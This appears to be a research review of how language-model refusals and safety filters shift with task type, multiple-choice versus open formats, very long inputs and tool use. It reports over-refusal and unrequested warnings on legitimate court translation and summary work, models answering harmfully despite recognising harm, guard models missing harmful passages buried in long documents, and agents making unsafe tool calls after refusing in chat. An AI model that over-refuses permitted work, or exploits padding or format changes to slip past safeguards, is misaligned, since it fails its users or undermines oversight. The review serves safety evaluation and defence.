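Staff at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use language models on the court's own computers to draft translations and summaries. Criminal cases often describe sexual and violent offences in detail. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a test from 100 passages in the court's public rulings. They chose the passages for how severe their content was, not for whether models refused them, and prepared each in French, German, Italian and English.

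They ran each of the resulting 5,200 prompts three times on five open models. Three judge models voted on whether each response was a refusal and whether it contained an unrequested warning. Their votes agreed almost perfectly on refusals and fairly well on warnings. Since the court has good reason to want the work done, every refusal in the table is an over-refusal.

| Model | Refused to summarise | Refused to translate | Added a warning to the summary | Added a warning to the translation |
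|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.7% | 7.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Apertus 70B | 0% | 0.2% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0.2% | 8.2% | 26.5% |

GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, refused to summarise twice as often as it refused to translate. Llama 3.3 showed a slight difference in the same direction. Llama 2 had refused to translate more often than to summarise, so the ranking of these two tasks varies between models, even those from the same developer. The other three models, including Gemma 4, almost never refused either task. However, Gemma 4 added a warning to more than a quarter of its translations, which refusal rates don't capture. A court clerk would have to remove these warnings, and they could bias a reader's view of the case.

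The output language sometimes mattered more than the task. Llama 3.3 refused 13.6% of translations into French but 1.9% of those into German. Fu and colleagues translated only into Chinese, so translation might have ranked differently in their experiment with another target language. Language also makes the court comparison slightly uneven, because a summary can be in the same language as the passage and a translation can't. Wuhrmann and colleagues also found that both GPT-OSS and Llama 3.3 refused more often when the instruction was in the passage's language than when it was in the output language.

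Running each prompt more than once showed that about 27% of the variation in outcomes came from randomness in how the models generate text. The same request could succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Experiments that run each prompt only once can't measure this variation.

Over-refusal varies even more across a wider range of tasks. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B harmless tasks to perform on text that was often sensitive. One prompt asks the model to translate a question about making chlorine gas at home, and the translation would not explain how to make it. The model wrongly refused 36.7% of translation prompts, 27.7% of sentiment analysis prompts and 24.0% of keyword extraction prompts. It refused only 1.6% of prompts to label each word's part of speech and 0.5% of prompts to put the words in random order.

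The prompts were not fully matched, and there were fewer than 50 each for translation and sentiment, so the difference between those two could be chance. The gap between listing keywords and labelling parts of speech is much too large to be chance, with 645 prompts for one and 186 for the other. The amount of text the model has to repeat can't explain this gap, since labelling parts of speech repeats the whole text and listing keywords repeats only a little. Perhaps the model is more likely to refuse when a task depends on what the text means. Differences in the texts could also account for part of the gap.

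Such refusals can defeat the purpose of a safety system. One way to detect toxic comments in many languages is to translate them and then run a classifier on the translations. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) reports that safety-trained models refuse to translate some of the toxic comments, so those comments never reach the classifier.

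## Experiments that change the answer format: multiple choice against open questions

Researchers have also tested whether safety training carries over to multiple-choice questions, where safety scores often fall steeply. The drop is hard to interpret because choosing the safer of two answers is a different skill from declining to write a dangerous one.

### The same questions with and without options

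Wang, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Fake Alignment*, put the same safety questions to 14 chat models in both formats. They wrote the questions by hand on five topics: fairness, harm to individuals, legality, privacy and civic virtue. The scores imply 75 questions, 15 per topic. One asks how to pick the lock on a neighbour's door. In the open format, the model wrote an answer and GPT-4 judged whether it was harmful. In the multiple-choice format, the model saw two answers, one safe (typically a refusal) and one harmful, and had to choose the better one.

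A low multiple-choice score might only mean that a model is bad at multiple choice. To check this, Wang and colleagues also gave the models 100 science questions in both formats. The table shows the share of questions that eight of the models got right or answered safely, and the average for all 14.

| Model | Science, multiple choice | Science, open | Safety, multiple choice | Safety, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
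| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 90% | 95% | 96.0% | 100% |
| Claude | 89% | 96% | 85.3% | 98.7% |
| InternLM-20B | 86% | 81% | 69.3% | 96.0% |
| Qwen-14B | 86% | 88% | 69.3% | 98.7% |
| Baichuan2-13B | 66% | 84% | 45.3% | 100% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 65% | 82% | 20.0% | 97.3% |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 71% | 66% | 17.3% | 85.3% |
| MOSS-SFT | 52% | 58% | 10.7% | 94.7% |
| Average of all 14 | 76.2% | 81.5% | 50.9% | 94.7% |

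On average, the models scored 5 points lower on science and 44 points lower on safety with multiple-choice questions than with open ones. This rules out a general inability to handle multiple choice as the main cause of the safety drop, because models that could not match letters to options would have done much worse on science too. The evidence is less clear for Baichuan2-7B, which lost 17 points on science as well as 77 on safety. It is clearer for ChatGLM2, which scored higher on science with options than without them but 68 points lower on safety.

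The control doesn't rule out every other explanation, because the safety questions were scored more strictly than the science questions. Wang and colleagues repeated each safety question with the options swapped, and the model passed only if it chose correctly every time. A model that guesses at random would pass at most a quarter of the questions (½ × ½), and a model that always picks the first option would pass none. Wang and colleagues don't describe swapping the options for the science questions. Baichuan2-7B, ChatGLM2 and MOSS all scored below 25% on safety. Scores that low could come from a strong preference for one position or from a real preference for harmful answers, and the overall scores aren't enough to tell which.

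A model can also pass the open safety questions by accident. A vague or confused reply to the lock-picking question contains nothing harmful, so it counts as safe, whereas a vague reply to a science question is wrong. A model that doesn't know the answer therefore loses points in both formats on science, but mainly in multiple choice on safety. Some of the 44-point gap would probably appear even in a model that understood safety equally well in both formats.

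The wording may matter as well. The models had to choose the "better" answer, which could reasonably mean the more helpful one. In a second version, Wang and colleagues told the models to judge whether each option was safe and then choose the safer one. The average score rose from 51% to 58%. Baichuan2-7B improved from 20% to 47%, but GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from 96% to 84%. Most of the gap remained, and because this version changed both the wording and the amount of reasoning, we can't tell which change helped.

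Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to mismatched generalisation, meaning that the models had memorised a style of answer to safety questions without learning what makes an answer safe. They call this "fake alignment", but the term doesn't imply deception by the model.

To test the explanation, researchers trained ChatGLM2 and MOSS on the test questions, with the text of the safe option as the response. Both models then scored 100% on the open questions. On multiple choice, ChatGLM2 rose only from 17.3% to 29.3% (nine questions), and MOSS fell from 10.7% to 6.7% (three questions). Both models could now produce a safe answer to every question, but they usually failed to choose that answer when it appeared next to a harmful one.

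This experiment is better evidence than the original comparison because the training covered exactly the right content and only the format was new. However, it tested only two small models after brief training on a few dozen questions, and larger and more varied training might carry over better. Training in the multiple-choice format was much more effective. Wang and colleagues turned the Do-Not-Answer questions into multiple-choice items and trained five models on them. ChatGLM2's share of test questions handled safely in both formats rose by 69 percentage points.

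### Requests, choices and judgements

SG-Bench, the test set by Mou and colleagues, contains 1,442 harmful queries, each in three forms: a plain request, a choice between a refusal and a harmful answer, and a judgement task in which the model labels each of those two answers safe or unsafe. The table gives the failure rates of eight of the 13 models.

| Model | Request | Choice | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
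| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 4.3% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0% | 6.5% | 15.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0% | 20.5% | 10.6% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 0.1% | 8.2% | 31.7% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 1.4% | 9.4% | 50.1% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.4% | 31.6% | 32.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 56.2% | 26.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.1% | 66.1% | 43.0% |

All 13 models failed more often when choosing or judging answers than when responding to requests. Seven did worse at judging than at choosing, and the other six did the reverse. ChatGLM3 chose the safe answer about nine times in ten but did no better than chance when judging answers one at a time. Half of the answers were safe, so a model that labelled every answer "safe" would do equally well.

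Some of the failures were refusals, which are a sign of too much caution. Mou and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo to sort the wrong multiple-choice responses into misjudgements and refusals to do the task. Llama-2-13B's failure rate was 31.6%, of which 17.8 percentage points were misjudgements and 13.9 were refusals.

For the other models in this breakdown, nearly all the failures were misjudgements. They made up 20.3 of GPT-3.5-turbo's 20.5 points and 52.6 of Llama-2-7B's 56.2. The breakdown covers only five models and excludes Llama-3-8B. That model did worse than a coin toss on multiple-choice questions, so it would be useful to know how often it refused.

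SG-Bench has no counterpart to the science questions in *Fake Alignment*, so it can't show how much of the failure comes from the format, but adding three worked examples to the prompt gives some indication. With the examples, Llama-3-8B's failure rate dropped from 66% to 23% on multiple-choice questions and from 43% to 16% on judgement tasks. Three examples couldn't have taught it much about harm, so it probably already had much of the necessary knowledge and didn't apply it in the unfamiliar format. With the same examples, however, GPT-4 Turbo's failure rate on multiple-choice questions rose from 6% to 25%.

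Asking for reasoning before the choice made 11 of the 13 models worse. Wang and colleagues found an improvement, but their step-by-step prompt included an instruction to choose the safer answer. The standard choice prompt in SG-Bench, like the original one in *Fake Alignment*, used the word "better" instead. If the reasoning version kept that wording, models may have reasoned about which answer was better rather than which was safer.

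### Bias, flattery and facts in newer models

The models in these two experiments are obsolete. Gringras compared the formats on five leading models of early 2026, in an experiment separate from his main study. He asked 220 questions from five tests, each question in both formats, and collected 4,400 responses. The table gives the share of safe or correct responses for each test.

| Test | What it measures | Multiple choice | Open | Difference |
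|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Resisting pressure to agree with the user's opinions | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points |
| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 points |
| AI facts | Knowing facts about AI models | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 point |
| MMLU | General academic knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 points |

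Changing the format moved four of the five scores by roughly 5 to 20 points. Models did better without answer options on the three safety tests and worse without them on academic knowledge. Options can help with knowledge because the model only has to recognise the right answer. Gringras suggests that they may hurt on sycophancy because they show the model the flattering answer.

The answer format even changed which model scored best on the same sycophancy questions. GPT-5.2 had the best multiple-choice score, with 57% against 42% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but Opus led by 75% to 60% in the open format.

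These differences don't come from format alone, because the two formats were also scored differently. A program compared each multiple-choice letter with an answer key, while another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the open answers. Suppose a passage mentions an older and a younger job applicant but doesn't reveal which one struggled with the computer. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. An open answer might warn against stereotypes and then lean towards the older applicant, and a lenient judge might accept it, whereas multiple choice leaves no room for such hedging. The open score could therefore be higher even if the model had the same bias in both formats.

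In one of several checks, Gringras had a language model review 30 of the open answers on stereotypes, and it found no lenient verdicts. On questions where the passage did contain the answer, accuracy was still higher in the open format (99.3%) than in multiple choice (91.1%), so credit for hedging can't be the whole explanation.

The AI facts were meant as a neutral control, but there were only ten. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between formats runs from −16 to +15 points, so the control could easily have missed an effect as large as the one on stereotypes. The lower open score on academic knowledge shows that open scoring didn't raise every score, but the judge used a different rubric for each test and may have been lenient on some of them. A few of the open knowledge questions were also defective because they still referred to the missing options. Blinded human scoring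 of the open answers would help to settle whether the judge was lenient. Without it, Gringras attributes the differences to the whole testing procedure and not to a change in the models' underlying safety.

### When software removes the options

The format of a question can also change unintentionally. In his main study, Gringras tested six models directly and inside three kinds of software that organise a model's work. In one of these, called map-reduce, the model splits a task into smaller questions, separate calls to the model (workers) answer them, and a final call combines the answers. Each worker receives only its own part of the task.

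Map-reduce lowered the average safety score over four tests by 7.3 points, from 75.9% to 68.6%. The other two arrangements, one letting the model use simple tools and the other having a second copy of the model criticise its answer, each lowered the score by less than one point.

Much of the map-reduce loss seems to come from the change in format. Gringras traced what each call received and found answer options in half of the tasks before the split but in only 8 of 423 worker inputs. The workers were answering open questions, and the final call had to turn their answers back into a letter. Gringras then restored the options to every worker's prompt, using 200 questions from TruthfulQA and BBQ.

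| Model | Safe answers when asked directly | With map-reduce | With map-reduce and options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the answer options recovered 91% of the loss for Opus, none of it for Llama 4, and about 60% across the five models. The restored prompts also told the workers to consider the options, so that instruction may explain some of the recovery. Longer reasoning probably did not cause the original loss, because asking models to reason at length without splitting the task changed their scores by between −0.4 and +5.5 points on a similar set of questions.

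The fourth test in the main study measures refusal directly, with 125 unsafe requests and 375 harmless ones that look alarming. Its score rose by 8.4 points under map-reduce, but this was not a clear improvement in safety. Over-refusal fell by 13.7 points, and some models also refused fewer unsafe requests, with Llama 4's refusal rate on these dropping from 94.4% to 83.2%. Since three quarters of the requests are harmless, a model can raise its score by refusing fewer requests of both kinds. These requests have no answer options to lose, so the change must have another cause, perhaps sub-questions that look more innocent than the original request.

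### Judging harm and refusing it

Apart from that last test, the multiple-choice tests above measure whether a model can identify a safe, unbiased or independent answer among the options. A low score doesn't show that a model would write something harmful, and the same models' open answers to harmful requests were nearly always safe.

Recognising a harmful request doesn't guarantee a safe response either. *Prefix Probing* (2025) reports that for about 5% of all harmful prompts, models recognised the harm when asked to classify the prompt but still gave a harmful answer. *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (2025), a study of defences against disguised requests, found much larger gaps in the same direction for most of the open models it examined. The translation experiment by Chu and colleagues, in which models often complied unless told to check the text first, fits this pattern. Testing whether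 a model recognises harmful requests is a poor substitute for testing whether it refuses them, and vice versa, because a model can do one without the other.

Testing whether format affects refusal requires questions that a model would refuse in open form. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) used WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that tests for knowledge useful in building weapons or attacking computers. They removed the options, reworded the questions where necessary, and asked Llama-3.1-8B each open question ten times. The model refused some questions in most of its attempts. When given the options, it almost never refused even those questions, and it answered them correctly about as often as the ones it never refused in open form. Qwen3-8B refused fewer open questions but showed the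 same pattern. Epifantsev and colleagues attribute this to competition between settling on a letter and refusing, based on the models' internal activations.

The scoring makes this contrast look somewhat clearer than it is. On multiple choice, the researchers recorded only the most likely next token, so they would have missed a letter followed by a refusal. In the open format, they searched full responses for typical refusal phrases. Whether the models should have refused the multiple-choice questions is also debatable. A letter identifies which of four existing answers is right, which is usually less useful to an attacker than an explanation, and developers need these answers to measure a model's knowledge. But a high WMDP score doesn't show how a model would respond if someone asked for the same information directly.

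The answer format can also make models less likely to refuse when they clearly should. In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found this in many of the 14 models they tested. Adding a refusal to the permitted answers largely restored refusal in five of the six models they checked. Developers of forms, moderation queues or other tools with fixed outputs could therefore include an option to decline or to pass the case to a person.

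## Experiments that change the length of the input

Many current models accept inputs of hundreds of thousands of tokens, enough for several novels, whereas HarmBench's direct requests average 18 tokens. When researchers lengthen the input, some models refuse more often, some refuse less often, and some barely change. The effect also depends on what text they add.

### Four possible explanations

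Suppose the hateful leaflet is on page thirty of the residents' association's fifty-page file, and a user asks for a summary. The leaflet is a small share of the input and may be thousands of tokens away from the instruction. The model has to read the whole file reliably to notice it, and few safety training examples looked like this. Each of these differences could affect whether the model refuses.

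| Explanation | Why refusal might change | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution | The harmful passage makes up less of the input and so has less influence | Adding harmless text weakens refusal, but filling the same space with copies of the harmful passage does not |
| Distance | The instruction is far from the harmful passage | Refusal depends on where the two are placed |
| Loss of ability | The model reads long text less reliably | Performance on harmless tasks falls too, and refusals may go either way |
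| Missing examples | Safety training included few inputs this long | Refusal weakens while performance on harmless tasks holds up |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. Testing the model on harmless tasks at the same lengths helps to separate two of them. If the model loses ability on long inputs, it should do worse on harmless tasks too, whereas a lack of long examples in safety training should not affect those tasks.

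### What long inputs do to ordinary tasks

Even recent models perform worse on long inputs, though the decline is much larger on some tasks than on others. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models, including GPT 5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. Recall, or finding a fact stated in the input, held up well. Models had much more trouble tracking a changing situation, such as which cup hides a ball after many swaps, and learning a pattern from many examples. Performance on these tasks fell by up to 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens.

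Recall can also fail at greater lengths. In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored 26 models on their average performance over a range of input lengths. When they raised the maximum length from 128,000 tokens to a million, the overall score fell by 24.3% on average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 8.5%, while GLM-4.7 lost 60.5%. GPT-5.2's score for retrieving information fell from 88 to 47, but the model remained nearly perfect at learning from examples.

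Problems can start well below 128,000 tokens. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 became less accurate as inputs grew, and that evidence near the middle of a text helped them least. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), the median loss in accuracy across 26 models was 10.4 percentage points as inputs grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Most models also became more likely to invent answers about things the documents never mention.

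A longer input can lower a model's accuracy even when the model can find the relevant passage. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put the information needed for a problem at the start of the input and the question at the end, with irrelevant text between them. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 problems word for word, but its accuracy in solving them fell by 24.2%.

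Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank space, and when the researchers moved the information next to the question, so neither distraction nor distance is necessary for accuracy to fall. But the size of the drop varied widely, and GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any of four tasks with up to 30,000 tokens of blank space. If judging harm works like solving these problems, a model could find a harmful passage in a long file and still fail to recognise that it is harmful.

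### Harmless padding around a harmful request

The simplest way to test the effect of length is to keep a harmful request fixed and surround it with irrelevant text. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues did this as a control in a larger experiment in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026). They inserted 100 plainly worded harmful requests at random points in books and ended each input with a neutral instruction to describe the complete procedure based on the inserted facts. The table gives the share of safe responses for seven of the 15 models.

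| Model | No book text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 91% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 89% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 55% |
| Average of all 15 | 100% | 96% | 95% |

Length had little effect on most of these models. Gemini 3 Flash accounted for more than half of the average loss at 64,000 tokens, and every other model stayed above 90%. The models did much worse when they had to infer an unstated harmful aim, even in short inputs.

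The scoring may understate the effect of length. A judge model rated each response from 1 to 5, and a response counted as unsafe only if it got a 5, meaning it fulfilled the harmful request. A model that overlooked the request therefore scored as safe. In a check with harmless requests, GPT-OSS-20B correctly identified 95% of them without book text but only 75% at 64,000 tokens. Its safety score on harmful requests was still 99% at that length, so it may have given some of its "safe" responses because it didn't find the request.

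Hadeliya and colleagues found much larger changes in agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. They tested the models on the 44 tasks of the public AgentHarm test, in a version with detailed instructions that the models could follow when there was no padding, and on harmless counterparts of those tasks. They added up to 200,000 tokens of padding, or fewer if a model could not take that many. The table gives the results when the padding was randomly chosen tokens placed after the task.

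| Model | Refusals without padding | Refusals with the longest padding | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | About 5% | About 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | About 80% | Between about 10% and 40% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Low | Higher near its input limit | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | Very high | Still very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested beyond |

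The result for Grok 4 Fast is given as a range because the paper is inconsistent: the abstract gives about 10%, whereas the results section describes the rate as half its original level. Either figure is a decrease. With 44 tasks, the margin of error on GPT-4.1-nano's increase is about 16 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a rise of 35 points.

Loss of ability explains much of this pattern. Grok 4 Fast refused less at 200,000 tokens, but it could no longer complete even harmless tasks, and its performance on harmful ones also collapsed, so the lower refusal rate didn't make it more useful to someone with a harmful aim. GPT-4.1-nano refused more as its performance on harmless tasks halved, which looks more like confusion than caution. At 800,000 tokens its refusal rate was lower again, while its performance had kept falling. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety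 training triggered some of the refusals.

The distance between the task and the model's response also seems to matter. GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast lost performance more slowly when the padding came before the task, which left the task closer to the response. The type of padding mattered too. GPT-4.1-nano did best on harmful tasks when the padding was fiction and worst when it described other tasks, perhaps because the descriptions gave it competing instructions. Both comparisons measured how much of a harmful task the agent completed, so they give only indirect evidence about refusal.

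Some of the agents refused only after using at least one tool. These late refusals made up a larger share of all refusals as the padding grew, especially for Grok 4 Fast. They count the same as immediate refusals in the refusal rate, even though the agent may already have searched for information or sent a message.

The two padding experiments are compatible. Most of the models that Fu, Shahgir and colleagues tested could still find and refuse a plain request at 64,000 tokens, and the sharpest changes in Hadeliya and colleagues' agents came beyond 50,000 tokens. The agents also had to keep track of a task with several steps, and that kind of ability suffers most on long inputs. These results can't be assumed to hold for real files, because users rarely submit 200,000 random tokens.

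### Harmful passages in long documents

A long document may contain a harmful passage that nobody has asked about, like the leaflet in the residents' file. Experiments on this have mostly tested whether models can detect the passage. Detecting it is different from refusing, but a model or filter that misses the passage can't respond to it appropriately.

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested guard models, the separate classifiers that screen a chat model's inputs and outputs. They placed short harmful texts in harmless Wikipedia passages, at total lengths from 256 to 32,768 words (roughly 40,000 tokens). The table gives the share of harmful inputs that five of the 13 guard models detected.

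| Guard model | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict setting) | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 55.5% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% |

The average detection rate across all the guard models fell from 76% to 25%. Their accuracy on harmless inputs hardly changed on average, so most of them were labeling more text safe rather than guessing at random. This failure is hard for a developer to notice because the filter doesn't start raising false alarms. A few guards failed more visibly, such as WildGuard, where about 40% of outputs at the greatest length were not in a usable format.

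Chen, Wu and Hu also filled the whole input with copies of the harmful text to separate the effect of length from that of dilution. Detection then fell by 18 points between the shortest and longest inputs, compared with 51 points when harmless text filled the rest of the input. Length alone seems to account for about a third of the loss, and dilution for most of the rest. This split is approximate because repeating the text also gives the guard many chances to detect it.

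Another test supports the same conclusion: shortening the input helped only if the harmful part remained. When six of the guards were given only the harmful text, their average detection rate rose from 48% to 70%. When they were given an equally long piece of the harmless text instead, it fell to 24%.

Some filters fail simply because they never process the end of the input. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) examines a guard method designed for at most 256 tokens. In a test of whether answers matched their source documents, the question and answer came after the document in each input, and the limit cut them off in every input longer than 1,000 tokens.

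Chat models show dilution too. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, gave three small open models numbered lists of sentences, mostly between 600 and 6,000 tokens long, and asked which sentences were harmful. When they added harmless sentences but kept the number of harmful ones fixed, the models found fewer of the harmful ones.

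Position mattered in this experiment too. In lists of 1,500 tokens, Llama 3 8B found harmful sentences most reliably in the first third and least reliably in the last. The instruction came before the list, so the sentences closest to the instruction were the easiest to find, as the distance explanation predicts. But this experiment can't rule out that the model simply attends more to the start of any text.

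Longer inputs sometimes led the models to raise fewer false alarms. When Llama 3 judged comments from one dataset one at a time, it called 37% of them toxic, although only 11% were. When the comments were presented in a list, it flagged a share closer to 11%, but often picked the wrong ones. A moderator who looked only at the total could conclude that the model was working well.

None of these detection tests involved summarising or translating the document. They are more directly relevant to moderation, where the purpose is to find the harmful passage.

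Huang, Liu and colleagues designed LongSafetyBench to separate poor reading from unsafe behaviour. It has about 1,000 multiple-choice questions, some on documents that are partly or wholly harmful. The four options typically represent misunderstanding the task, failing to find the relevant information, noticing the harm but responding unsafely, and responding safely. The distinction is useful, but the main results all come from tests with a limit of 32,000 tokens, so they can't show the effect of length. To stay within that limit, the researchers cut text from the middle of longer inputs, which could have removed some of the harmful passages.

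### Harmful questions about a document

A user can also ask a harmful question about a harmless document. For example, someone might upload a police guide to preventing fraud and ask how to use it to commit fraud. Lu and colleagues tested such requests in their LongSafety benchmark, using web documents that covered risky subjects and averaged roughly 7,000 tokens.

Lu and colleagues gave 16 models each instruction with and without its document. All 16 scored lower on safety with the document, but the scoring was stricter in that condition. The models responded to each instruction twice, once with it placed before the document and once with it placed after, and both responses had to be safe. Without the document, a single safe response was enough.

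The stricter rule would lower scores even if documents had no effect. If a model responds safely with probability p and its two responses are independent, both are safe with probability p², so a model that scored 80% on instructions alone would score 64%. Two responses to the same instruction tend to agree, so the rule alone should usually lower scores by less than this. The last column of the table gives p² for eight of the models.

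| Model | Safe without document | Safe with document, both positions | Expected from stricter scoring alone (p²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% | 80.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84.3% | 48.3% | 71.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.9% | 51.6% | 59.1% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.2% | 31.3% | 52.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2% | 13.4% | 55.1% |
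| Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 12.3% | 15.7% |

The scoring could account for most of the loss for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral-7B, but less than a third of it for Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the models therefore did become less safe when given a document. These models are now old, and the effect may be larger or smaller in current ones.

Removing the document can also change the task. An instruction to summarise or rewrite a text makes little sense without the text, and a reply requesting the text would presumably count as safe. Safety also differed by task when the long documents were included. The average safety score was 46% for question answering and below 30% for summarising, rewriting, brainstorming and writing new text.

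Lu and colleagues ran two further tests to find out what caused the loss. In one, they paired 400 instructions with the original document, an unrelated document or random words, all of the same length. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama 3.1 models were all least safe with the original document. The type of text mattered less for the Llama models than for the GPT models.

The other test varied the length of the document while keeping its most relevant paragraphs. The Llama models became steadily less safe as the document got longer. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe with the first 500 words but hardly changed after that, so most of the apparent effect of length on them came from having any relevant text at all. A relevant document might make a harmful request look like an ordinary reading task, or supply details that the model would not have provided on its own.

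Meta tested its Llama 3 405B model on a similar task. In an example from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the document describes the Irish Republican Army and the user asks how to infiltrate and manipulate the group. Llama 3 gave fewer unsafe answers than either of two unnamed competitors, but it refused harmless questions about long documents more often than one of them. Meta did not report results for the same questions without the documents, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of length. Meta also reports that many examples of unsafe behaviour in one prompt can make a model less likely to refuse, unless developers train against this.

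### Whether longer safety examples would help

A lack of long safety examples in training is the hardest explanation to test from outside, because commercial developers don't publish their safety data. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses to plain requests hidden in 64,000 tokens of text. Their developers may have trained them on long safety examples, or training on short examples may have carried over to long inputs.

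Open models allow a more direct test because researchers can change their training data. Huang, Liu and colleagues found that training on long safety examples improved LongSafetyBench scores more than training on a mixture of short safety examples and ordinary long ones. This suggests that a lack of long safety examples is part of the problem, at least for small open models.

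## Experiments that give the model tools

Giving a model tools adds tool descriptions to the input, lets the model act as well as write, and lengthens the input as results come back. If the model then refuses less often, the cause could be the task, the answer format, the length or some mixture of these. Researchers have only partly separated these effects.

### How a model uses tools

A tool is a function that software runs when the model calls it, such as searching the web, sending an email or looking up a patient's record. The developer describes each tool in the model's input, usually in JSON, a machine-readable format. The description gives the tool's name, its purpose and the values it needs, such as a city and a temperature unit for a weather tool. The model can then write prose, a structured call to the tool, or both. The software runs the call and adds the result to the model's input,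 and the model then makes another call or writes its answer.

Suppose the residents' association gives its model an email tool, and someone asks it to send the hateful leaflet to every landlord in the area. A written refusal doesn't stop the emails if the same response also calls the tool, because the software executes the call regardless of the text. Researchers therefore have to score the tool calls as well as the text.

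### Requests refused in chat but carried out with tools

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Half are harmful, and these form 384 matched sets, each with three versions of the same request: a chat prompt without tools, an ordinary prompt with tools, and a prompt with tools that adds pressure, such as a claim to have special authority.

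Each field has five tools, and each tool has a rule that defines an unsafe call. One rule forbids fetching a patient's record with protected health information included. The rules wrongly flag only 1.4% to 3.4% of each model's harmless runs with tools.

The main measure is conditioned divergence, the share of requests refused in chat whose tool version produced an unsafe call:

conditioned divergence = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools) ÷ (requests refused in chat)

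Qwen3-14B, for example, refused about 289 of the 384 harmful requests (75.3%) in chat. When it had tools, it made unsafe calls for about 150 of those 289, a conditioned divergence of 51.9%.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe calls, all harmful requests | Conditioned divergence | Conditioned divergence under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 54.4% | 51.9% | 65.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% | 34.7% |
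| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 17.2% | 13.2% | 10.7% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 11.2% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

Qwen's refusals in chat were a poor predictor of whether it would make unsafe tool calls. The figures imply that it made unsafe calls for about 62% of the requests it had answered in chat and 52% of those it had refused. Chat refusals were a better predictor for Llama, with implied rates of about 48% for requests it had answered and 23% for those it had refused.

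A high conditioned divergence doesn't by itself mean that tools made a model more harmful overall. The measure starts from requests the model refused in chat, so it leaves out those the model answered in chat but handled safely with tools. Mistral failed to refuse 56.5% of the harmful requests in chat but made unsafe calls for only 35.4%. The rate with tools was also lower for Gemma and Command R, and much higher only for Qwen. The two rates aren't equivalent, because a model with tools can still write a harmful answer without calling any of them.

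A low figure can also make a model that seldom uses tools look safer than it is. Command R called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

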